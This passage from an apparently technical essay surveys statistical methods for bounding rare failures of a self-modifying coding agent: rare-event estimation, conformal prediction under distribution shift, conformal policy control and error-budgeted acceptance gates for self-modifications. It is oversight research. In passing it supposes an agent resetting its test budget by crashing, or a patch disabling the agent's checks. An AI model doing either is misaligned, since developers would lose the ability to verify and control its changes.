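The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't have to find a failure. In the best version, the researchers run *n* random inputs through a model and record the internal activations from which it computes its output. They split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combine every first part with every second part. This gives *n*² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method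 assumes the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token highest, and they used over four billion random inputs to find tokens for which this had a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the event even once. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Before scoring, however, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Developers estimating a real agent's disaster rate have no known probabilities with which to make this adjustment.

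The inputs were also artificial, with each token drawn independently, and the event was a single token, whereas a disastrous patch may be hundreds of tokens long. Wu and Hilton suggest that a formal definition could still cover such cases, for example by counting code as buggy if another language model classifies it as buggy. The result would then depend on that model's classifications.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a series of less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to probabilities in the same range. If a score rises as an input gets closer to causing the failure, a probability of 10^−9 might be split into nine steps, each passed by one in ten of the inputs that reach it. Estimating each step from 10,000 inputs would take 90,000 in total. The method works well if failures have near misses, but Littlewood and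 Strigini warned that software often has none. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail completely on the next. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several other recent papers on rare-event methods for language models, some of which look for rare inputs and others for rare results of random sampling.

### Extrapolating from the worst tasks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave over many more requests than they test. For each request they test, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the first response is harmless. They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests.

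Their forecast assumes that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape, which extreme value theory partly justifies. If *Q*(n) is the highest failure probability typically found among *n* requests, then −ln *Q*(n) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a disastrous patch, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *Q* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. Two more steps bring it to about 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a 13% chance of producing a disastrous patch. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

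Most of the experiments measured how likely Claude models were to give specific harmful instructions for making chemical or biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

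These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but less useful as guarantees, because a method that underestimates the risk a third of the time doesn't provide a 95% upper bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, and they assumed that test and deployment requests came from the same distribution. The method also needs measurable probabilities to extrapolate from. If 100 sampled patches for each of 1,000 tasks include no disasters, every measured probability is zero and there is no trend to fit. Developers could sometimes calculate the probability of a specific bad output directly from the model, but a disastrous patch can take too many forms to list.

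### Reading the probability from the network

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it roughly.

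Butler and Finelli objected to this same multiplication. Three million samples would probably not reveal a joint failure rate of 10^−7, even though that is 100 billion times the estimate. Here, however, the evidence for independence is supposed to come from understanding how the network computes its output. If researchers can establish independence that way, the objection no longer applies, but most of the guarantee then comes from the analysis rather than the samples.

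The clearest progress so far is on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some of the ways the distribution departs from a bell curve. It does this without running the network on any input.

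In one experiment, researchers estimated how often a unit in a network 256 units wide would exceed a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about six million samples to do as well. The advantage depends on the network's shape. In a related test on deeper networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

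Training undermines the approximation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but specific, more complicated ones can matter much more in a trained network. The proposed remedy is to monitor training, record structure as it forms, and give the estimator that record as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, acknowledges that the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

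Even if such an estimator worked, its estimate would come without a δ. It would rely on many heuristic assumptions, mostly of independence, any of which might be false. The Center hopes that whenever one fails, there is a structural reason that someone can find and add to the advice. The estimator would also need a description of the inputs. For a random network, this is a formula, but a coding agent's inputs are whatever tasks its users bring, and by the same account, the Center has given little concrete thought to describing them.

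## Guarantees when the inputs or the model change

Every bound so far refers to one distribution of tasks and one generator, and both may change after the test.

Sometimes only the mix of tasks changes. Requests about permission checks might rise from 5% of the total to 10%, while the correctness of any given patch stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The standard of correctness can also change. If a library drops a function, a patch that worked last month now crashes. The tasks look the same, so only fresh judgements of correctness will reveal the problem. The agent can also cause a shift itself. Each patch it installs changes the generator, and users may respond to a better agent by giving it harder work.

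### Two rules for transferring a bound

Let *e*(x) be the chance that the generator gets task *x* wrong, and let *p*(x) and *q*(x) be the task's old and new probabilities. Under covariate shift *e* stays the same, so the error rate changes by

> the sum over all tasks of ( q(x) − p(x) ) · e(x)

Since *e*(x) lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is a generator that fails on every task that has become more common and on no others. The increase then equals the total probability those tasks have gained, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P, Q). This gives the first rule:

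> new error rate ≤ old error rate + TV(P, Q)

The second rule uses the density ratio *w*(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how many times more common a task has become. If the ratio is never above *b*, each task contributes at most *b* times as much error as before, so

> new error rate ≤ b × old error rate

Which rule gives the tighter bound depends on the shift. When permission tasks go from 5% to 10%, the distance is five percentage points and the largest ratio is 2. The first rule raises the 0.30% bound from 1,000 error-free patches to 5.3%, while the second raises it to 0.60%. If instead 2% of the new tasks are of a kind the old distribution never produced, and the mix of the others is unchanged, the ratio is infinite. The second rule then gives no useful bound, while the first gives about 2.3%.

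More testing on the old tasks hardly improves that figure. With 10,000 error-free patches instead of 1,000, the tested part of the bound falls from 0.30% to 0.03%, but the total only falls to 2.03%. The generator may handle the new requests well, but the test provides no evidence about them.

Developers also have to know how large the shift is. If they can recognise a new kind of request, they can count it, and finding none in 1,000 recent tasks bounds its share at 0.30%. Detecting an arbitrary shift is much harder, because two samples of 1,000 bug reports may have no report in common even if they come from the same distribution. The developers therefore have to assume something about which features matter.

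Both rules also cover a change of generator if they are applied to task-patch pairs. A patch's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token patch 1% more likely, the whole patch becomes about 145 times as likely (1.01^500). If that is the largest ratio, the second rule raises the bound on the error rate from 0.30% to 43%.

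### Reweighting the old examples

The two rules ignore which tasks went wrong. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, make use of that information by reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new distribution. Split conformal prediction, described earlier, ranks 999 calibration scores and takes the 950th as its threshold. The weighted version works as follows:

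1. Give each calibration task the weight w(x), its density ratio.
2. Give the new task its own weight, and treat its unknown score as infinite.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Go through the scores from lowest to highest, adding up the weights, and stop when the sum reaches 95%. That score is the threshold.

Without a shift, all the weights are equal and the threshold is again the 950th score. The proof is similar, but given all 1,000 tasks in no particular order, each task's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight instead of equal. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

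Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test data to favour certain values of two of the five input variables. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage on the shifted data. Weighting by the true ratio raised the average to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples do most of the work. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

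> (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If permission tasks rise from 5% to 10% of all tasks, the 999 calibration tasks are about as informative as 950 tasks drawn from the new mix. If permission tasks rise to half of all tasks, that number falls to about 190.

The true ratio is seldom known, but developers can estimate it without judging any new patches by training a classifier to tell old tasks from new ones. If the classifier gives a task a probability *c* of being new, then *c*/(1 − *c*) is proportional to the density ratio, and the constant cancels when the weights are normalised. On the aerofoil data, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. That was a favourable case, with five numerical inputs and a shift of exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes. Bug reports are free text, and a classifier may distinguish old from new by a change of template unrelated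 to difficulty.

The method also requires that every kind of new task could have occurred under the old distribution. With 999 calibration tasks and a 5% failure rate, a new task that has become more than about 53 times as common takes up over 5% of the total weight. The threshold is then infinite, and a filter that returns sets must return every candidate. This failure is visible, but an estimated ratio can hide it. In the aerofoil experiment, the random-forest classifier sometimes gave a point a 100% probability of being new, which implied an infinite weight. The researchers capped its probabilities at 99%, which kept the weights finite but didn't supply the missing examples.

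### A confidence level for the shifted error rate

Weighted conformal prediction gives an average guarantee. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) obtain the two-level kind, in which the error rate on the new distribution is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. They keep each old example with probability *w*(x)/*b*, where *b* is the largest value of the ratio *w*(x). The kept examples are independent draws from the new distribution, so the exact binomial bound applies to them.

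On average, this keeps only 1/*b* of the examples. When the share of permission tasks doubles, the developers keep all 50 permission tasks out of 1,000 and about 450 of the other 950. If there are no errors on these 500, the bound is 0.60%, the same as the ratio rule gives. If the original test instead had five errors, all on routine tasks, and two of them remain, the bound is about 1.3%, compared with 2.1% from doubling the original bound.

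When the ratios are uncertain, Park and colleagues group examples into ten bins and compute an interval for the ratio in each. They then assume the worst case by giving the highest plausible weight to examples on which the prediction set fails and the lowest to those on which it succeeds. The intervals also rely on the densities being fairly smooth within each bin.

They tested this on image classifiers, aiming for a set of labels that misses the right one at most 10% of the time:

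| New images | Error without correction | Error with correction | Labels per set, without | Labels per set, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 7.8% | 13.1 of 345 | 40.3 of 345 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 7.8% | 36.4 of 345 | 216.4 of 345 |
| Distorted photographs | 12.7% | 6.1% | 9.3 of 1,000 | 35.8 of 1,000 |

The correction kept the error rate below 10%, but for infographics the sets contained most of the possible labels. The simpler approach of requiring an error rate of at most 10%/*b* on the old images did worse, returning every label for infographics and distorted photographs. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated ratios missed the right label on 11.4% of infographics.

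For a filter that abstains, the equivalent would be to withhold most patches, which might leave the agent unable to do the new work.

### Adjusting after each mistake

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no density ratio and makes no assumption about how tasks change. Their adaptive conformal inference adjusts the filter after every outcome. Let α be the target failure rate, α_t the failure rate that the filter is set to allow on task *t*, and γ a small step size. After each task,

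> α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − failure_t)

where failure_t is 1 if the filter failed and 0 otherwise. A failure makes the filter much stricter, and a success makes it slightly more lenient.

Adding up the updates shows why this works. After *T* tasks, the number of failures minus α*T* equals (α_1 − α_(T+1))/γ. The allowance can never fall far below zero, because at zero the filter becomes so cautious that it can't fail, either by returning every possible answer or by withholding the patch. With a target of 5%, a starting allowance of 5% and a step of 0.01, it follows that

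> failures in T tasks ≤ 0.05 · T + 6

This holds for every sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary picks. After 10,000 tasks there can be at most 506 failures, or just over 5%.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. In the first 1,000 tasks it allows 56 failures, which could all concern permission checks. A filter that returned every possible answer for 19 tasks and nothing for the twentieth would also average 5% failures, without using any information about the tasks. The method adjusts only after a failure, which is fine for forecasting electricity demand, but if the fortieth patch disables the agent's checks, adjusting afterwards won't help. The update also requires finding out soon after each output whether it was correct, and a fault in a patch may take months to appear.

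### When the agent causes the shift

An agent that chooses its own next step creates a dependence between old and new data. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle this. Suppose that *f* is the joint probability density of all the data, in order. The weight of example *i* becomes the probability that it came last, given all the values but not their order:

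> weight of i = (sum of f over orderings that put i last) / (sum of f over all orderings)

If the data are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density and the weights are equal. Under covariate shift, the weights are those of Tibshirani and colleagues. The formula also gives a valid prediction set for any other density, so the difficulty is in computing the set.

With 999 calibration examples and one new one, there are 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. The developers would also need to know *f*. They can avoid part of this requirement if the agent selects inputs with known probabilities and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. The unknown relation then appears in every term and cancels, leaving only the agent's selection probabilities. The exact computation still grows by a factor of roughly 1,000 with each further step, so the researchers approximate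 the weights using only the last few steps.

In simulated protein design, a model repeatedly chose which protein to test next and learned from the result. An approximate correction using only the last three or four steps kept coverage on target over ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and a correction for a single step fell short. Some of the intervals were infinitely wide, however. In a second set of experiments, a model chose its own training examples for 70 steps. The approximate correction again met its target. Gibbs and Candès's online method did not, but its guarantee is about long-run averages, and 70 steps is a short run.

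These agents chose from a known list with probabilities that the researchers could calculate. A coding agent can calculate the probability of its own tokens, but *f* also includes how users' requests will change in response to its new abilities, which the agent can't calculate.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ). Their sensitivity condition limits how strongly the data react:

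> distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ s × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Repeated retraining provably converges if *s* is less than the ratio of two constants, the first measuring how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and the second how fast its slope changes with the data.

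Suppose an agent's developers tune it for tasks of difficulty θ, and users respond with tasks whose average difficulty is 2 + 0.5θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retuning gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4, where the agent suits the tasks it attracts. If users instead respond with 2 + 1.5θ, the sequence is 2, 5, 9.5 and so on, and it grows without limit. With squared-error loss, the two constants are equal, so the condition is that *s* is below 1.

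The theorem is about where retraining ends up. It doesn't bound the error rate at each step, and a stable model can still make many mistakes. The condition also suits numerical parameters better than software, where changing one character can remove a permission check. Because such a small edit can have a very large effect, there may be no useful value of *s*.

Engineers can support a guarantee at every update if they can derive, from the system itself, a limit on how much the update can raise its errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this for teams of robots that keep safety margins based on past errors. Changing a margin changes how the robots move, which changes the errors. If the update can raise an error score by at most *M*, adding *M* to the old threshold preserves its coverage. The robots' equations of motion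 can help engineers calculate *M*. A coding agent has no comparable equations, but its developers could limit the change by design.

### Conformal Policy Control

This is the approach of Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average risk is already within the user's tolerance α, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, as a language model does for each possible patch. The method deploys a compromise between the two:

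> π_β(a) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a) and β · π₀(a)

The parameter β limits how far the new policy can raise an action's probability. The compromise is the safe policy when β is so small that the limit applies to every action, and the new policy when β is so large that the limit never applies.

Take an agent that writes three kinds of patch, with β = 2:

| Kind of patch | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | Compromise |
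|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair | 90% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Rewrite of a module | 9.9% | 50% | 19.8% | 49.5% |
| Change to permission checks | 0.1% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The capped numbers add up to 40%, so dividing by 0.4 turns them into probabilities. This division raises the largest increase from twofold to fivefold. The agent doesn't have to calculate the whole table. It can draw a patch from the new policy, accept it with a probability equal to the capped number divided by the uncapped one, and otherwise draw again. Here it accepts every small repair, about 40% of rewrites and fewer than 1% of changes to permission checks.

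The remaining problem is how to choose β. The safe policy has produced *n* actions with known losses, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For each β, the method reweights those actions by π_β/π₀ to estimate the compromise's risk. Picking the most ambitious β that looks safe would favour estimates that happen to be too low, much as picking the best of 50 prompts did earlier. Prinster and colleagues therefore add an imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss *B*, and require

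> ( w₁·loss₁ + … + w_n·loss_n + w_max·B ) / ( w₁ + … + w_n + w_max ) ≤ α

The procedure starts with the smallest β and increases it until the check fails, then uses the last value that passed. In later rounds, the calibration data can include actions from earlier compromises, weighted accordingly.

Under the theorem, the expected loss is at most

> α + max(α, B − α) × instability

where instability is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration example replaces another. This extra term matters when α is small. With α at 1% and *B* at 1, an instability of 1% adds about a percentage point, which doubles the permitted risk. The researchers prove that their cap makes the policy itself change smoothly with β, but the size of the instability still depends on the data.

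The guarantee holds on average over tasks and calibration sets, and it assumes that the distribution of tasks stays the same. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments treat all past policies as one mixture and use the largest weight found in a sample in place of the true maximum. They therefore test an approximation to the procedure in the theorem.

In the experiment most like self-improvement, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed 32-token sequences in a simplified version of protein design, where some sequences are invalid. The researchers trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then updated it over 20 rounds using feedback on its own proposals. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon passed 80%, but with control it stayed near the chosen tolerance while the scores still improved. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly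 better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

The other tests of policy control also succeeded. On three datasets, a model that chose its own training examples kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while its predictions improved. In a two-dimensional optimisation problem, violations stayed well below the 40% tolerance, whereas a standard method exceeded it at every setting tried. An experiment on medical answers tested a related method that filters claims without changing the policy.

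These results show that the method can restrain an optimiser that would otherwise go badly wrong. Tolerances of 20%, 40% and 60% suit experiments in which a failure wastes one attempt, but an agent rewriting its own software would need far lower failure rates.

### How much change the limit permits

The calibration formula shows what happens at lower rates. Suppose that the safe policy has produced 1,000 patches with no failures. The weights average about 1, so their sum is close to 1,000, and the condition becomes

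> w_max / (1,000 + w_max) ≤ α

| Tolerated failure rate | Largest increase in any patch's probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 111-fold |
| 1% | 10-fold |
| 0.3% | 3-fold |
| 0.1% | none |

At a tolerance of 0.1%, 1,000 clean examples are barely enough to justify keeping the old policy. At a tolerance of 10^−5, the developers would need about 100,000 clean examples to justify no change and a million to justify a tenfold increase. Failures among the examples would usually reduce the amount of change they could justify.

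Spread over a 500-token output, even a tenfold increase in probability allows each token to become less than 0.5% more likely on average. A model that has learned a better way to write patches will probably differ from its predecessor by much more than that. The cap would then reject most of its distinctive patches, and the remaining ones would look much like the old agent's.

Small permitted changes can still add up, depending on the reference policy. Prinster and colleagues allow the reference to be either the original safe policy or the previous compromise. If it is the original, the agent can never move far from it unless the developers collect enough data to raise the cap. If it is the previous compromise, ten rounds of threefold increases could make a patch 59,000 times as likely. Each round also adds its own tolerated risk, so if the agent installs one patch per round at a tolerance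 of 0.3%, the developers should be prepared for three failures in 1,000 rounds, before allowing for instability.

The cap is strictest on behaviour that the old agent never showed. If π₀ gives a patch zero probability, so does every compromise, however good the patch is. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, but a patch that the old model would write once in 10^30 attempts would still almost never appear after a tenfold increase. The developers could mix some of the new model's behaviour into the safe policy, but they would then have to test that behaviour to show that the mixture was safe.

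This excludes some of the most valuable self-modifications. Suppose a patch gives the agent a debugger it has never had. Every run that uses the debugger has zero probability under the old software, so there is no finite density ratio and no old example to reweight. The method can let the old agent write and install the patch if the patch itself is likely enough, but the guarantee covers what the agent later does with the debugger only if the loss includes those actions, not just whether the patch passes its tests. To include them, the developers have to judge runs of the new agent, perhaps in a sandbox where a failure does no harm, and treat it as a new generator.

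## Testing each self-modification within a fixed error budget

Conformal Policy Control keeps a new agent close enough to the old one for old test results to remain useful. Developers can instead let a patch change the agent by any amount and test the patched agent before installing it. In the running example, the incumbent is (θ, Σ₀) and the candidate is (θ, Σ₁). An acceptance gate installs the candidate only if fresh evidence shows it is better.

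This kind of comparison can extend an earlier guarantee to later versions. If the first version's error rate is at most 1% and every change that passes the gate lowers it, every later version's error rate is also at most 1% on the same distribution of tasks. The developers need one test of the absolute error rate and a gate that is very unlikely to pass a change that doesn't lower it.

Testing each change at the usual 5% level isn't reliable enough. If an agent proposes 40 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. Developers can instead set a limit on the total probability of wrongly accepting a change over the whole sequence. They then divide this limit, called the error budget, among the tests.

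### Gradual decline in medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this problem for programs that help doctors make diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which manufacturers can't change after approval. It was considering letting manufacturers install updates without further review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues looked for a procedure that would be safe even if a manufacturer proposed harmful updates.

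One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detects 87% of blockages and gives the right answer for 89% of scans without one. An update may raise one figure and lower the other, so the rule for accepting updates has to allow small drops. They call an update acceptable if neither figure falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises.

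With a margin of two points, ten updates in a row could each lower detection by two points while slightly improving the other figure. Detection would fall from 87% to 67%, although every update was acceptable compared with the version before it. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. It can happen even if every test result is correct, and mistaken approvals add to it. Comparing every update with the original version limits the total decline, but an update can then undo most of the progress made since. In simulations, policies that used either comparison at a fixed error level regularly led to bio-creep.

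Feng and colleagues designed two policies that control errors over the whole sequence. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the share of approvals that are bad. If the expected number is at most 0.05 over the product's life, the chance of even one bad approval is at most 5%. Both policies controlled bio-creep in the simulations with little loss in their ability to approve useful updates. But the error budget can run down, and later updates then need stronger evidence, until even good ones are unlikely to pass. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after α, the symbol for a test's error probability.

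The simulations assumed that the patient population stays the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that these methods control errors only if the data are independent draws from one distribution over the entire period. The wait for correct answers is another obstacle. For a blood test that predicts cancer, the correct answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, and the test's own result may affect what the doctor does.

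### From formal proof to a statistical certificate

*Statistical Gödel Machines*, by Wu and colleagues, requires a strict improvement on a single score, so there is no margin for bio-creep to use up. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development tasks.
2. The gate freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the details of the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number *k* and reserves α_k, the probability of a false acceptance allowed for that attempt, before anyone sees the results.
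4. It runs both versions on the same newly drawn tasks and compares their scores.
5. It installs the candidate if the evidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise keeps the incumbent.

Attempt *k* uses α_k of the error budget even if it fails or is interrupted. Restarting the system must not reset *k* to 1, because an agent could then get a new budget by crashing.

If a right patch scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on each task, *X*, is +1 when only the candidate is right, −1 when only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The candidate is an improvement if μ, the average of *X* over the whole task distribution, is above zero.

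The developers would like to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. But with a standard two-sided 5% test, checking at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate to about 19%. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error probability however often they check.

Wu and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate at each task:

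> wealth after n tasks = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λX_n)

With λ at a quarter, a win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected wealth never rises, so the wealth is a supermartingale. Steinhardt proposed using such quantities to limit risk in 2013. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity, starting at 1, ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the wealth after every task and accept the candidate once it reaches 1/α_k. The best stake depends on the unknown size of the gain, so the gate can average the wealth from several stakes fixed in advance.

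### Dividing the budget

One way to divide a budget of δ over an unlimited number of attempts is

> α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total is exactly δ. The first candidate has to bring the gambler's wealth to 40, which takes 17 straight wins at a quarter stake. The thousandth has to bring it to about 20 million, which takes 76.

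The theorem states that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The history before attempt *k* fixes the candidate, the incumbent and α_k, so it also fixes whether the candidate is better, although nobody knows which is the case. A false acceptance is possible only if the candidate isn't better, and the gate then accepts it with probability at most α_k. The chance of a false acceptance on attempt *k* is therefore at most the average of α_k over all possible histories. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of these averages, which is at most δ because the α_k add up to at most δ in every history.

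The attempts don't have to be independent, and the agent may use everything it learned from earlier tests to design its next patch. It only has to commit to the patch before seeing the new results. If the scoring method and the distribution of tasks also stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the agent's true score.

This guarantee is much weaker than the Gödel machine's theorem, which compared the agent's whole future with and without the change. It doesn't ensure that the agent will find any improvements, or that an accepted change will help it find more later. The rule also counts accepting a neutral change as an error. If a patch closes a security hole that none of the tasks exercises, its measured gain is zero, and the gate is designed to reject it.

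### How many comparisons an improvement takes

For a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, with a sample size fixed in advance, Wu and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a probability of at least 1 − β of accepting a candidate whose true gain is μ:

> n > (2/μ²) × ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )²

A gain of 0.01 means one more correct patch in every 100. With δ at 5% and a 90% chance of accepting the candidate, the formula gives:

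| Attempt | Allowed error | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 368,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 631,000 |

The thousandth test allows an error probability 500,000 times smaller than the first but needs less than three times as many pairs. The size of the gain affects the number of pairs far more, since detecting a gain of ten points instead of one would take a hundredth as many.

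A thousand attempts at the one-point gain would take about 575 million pairs. Developers who know that there will be at most 1,000 can divide the budget equally, which lowers the total to about 435 million. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, use an equal division of this kind, with a fresh validation set for every round. ("Harness" is a common name for the software around a model, which we have been calling Σ.)

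Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of pairs, but often far more than necessary. If only the candidate is right on 2% of tasks and only the incumbent is right on 1%, an exact test that uses only these disagreements needs between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs for the first attempt and about 13,000 for the thousandth. At four hours of an engineer's time per output, approving one patch with 3,000 pairs still takes about 12 working years.

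Testing each self-modification before accepting it gives up the main way sampling saves work, since every change needs its own test, just as every change to a Gödel machine needs its own proof. But the test covers the patched agent as a whole, which proofs about individual patches usually don't. The work of testing is also spread over everything the new version does until the next change, so this approach makes more sense for occasional large upgrades than for frequent small repairs.

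### What happened in the experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a small problem with known answers. The "agent" was a setting for Simpson's rule, a method of numerical integration, and its score was the share of 36 integrals that it computed to within a given tolerance. Each run made 40 proposals to change the setting. Every policy except outright rejection screened proposals on eight pairs, and two of them then ran a betting test on up to 1,024 more. These are the results of 2,000 runs at a tolerance of 0.001:

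| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Betting test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Betting test with a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full gate prevented the false acceptances but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening alone. Every run with a false acceptance under screening had accepted a change that lowered the score. The second row shows that the extra evidence prevented the false acceptances here, while the shared budget only increased resource use. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the gate.

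The budget had more effect in simulations where some proposals were good, some useless and some harmful. Across four settings, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false acceptance without the budget, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with it. The budget also lowered final utility in all four settings. Where the best changes were worth 0.25, average final utility fell slightly, from 1.30 to 1.25. Where they were worth only 0.10, it fell from 0.12 to 0.03, because the gate accepted 0.3 useful changes per run instead of 1.3.

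Nearly all the errors the budget prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect. Without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. Developers of a real agent would probably not want to give up three-quarters of its progress to avoid harmless patches, though they wouldn't know in advance that the patches were harmless.

The gate accepted few changes for two reasons. First, the tenth attempt had to pass at a level stricter than 5%, which cut the chance that a change worth 0.10 would pass the betting test from 28.7% to 4.6%. Second, the test's fixed stake of 0.2 was slightly too high for a gain that small, so the gambler's wealth tended to shrink even when the candidate was better. A better test would have helped, but no valid test limited to the same 512 observations could have given such a change more than a 14.6% chance of passing at the tenth attempt.

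The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, chose the best on development images, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and its parent alone 954 times, a gain of 11.9 points, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher than its parent on the development images, but in the comparison it alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On a final set of held-out images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points.

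Training took about four hours. Each comparison took about half a minute because every photograph already had a label. Both rounds drew from the same pool, which is valid if the gate makes new random draws after freezing each candidate. The certificate then covers accuracy on that pool, not on new photographs. The procedure worked from start to finish in this run, but two attempts are far too few to check a 5% error budget.

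The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported more successes, which Wu and colleagues no longer count as certified improvements. These include two accepted changes in a 40-round ImageNet-100 run, and acceptances on CIFAR-10, another image set, and on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. On CIFAR-10, the average gain over 25 runs was 2.35 points, but one of the published lower bounds was −79.66 points. Wu and colleagues also report a gain of 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 from matched runs; an earlier figure of 5.5 used a different baseline. These results may still reflect real improvements, but the evidence doesn't meet the method's own standard.

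### Why acceptances can run out

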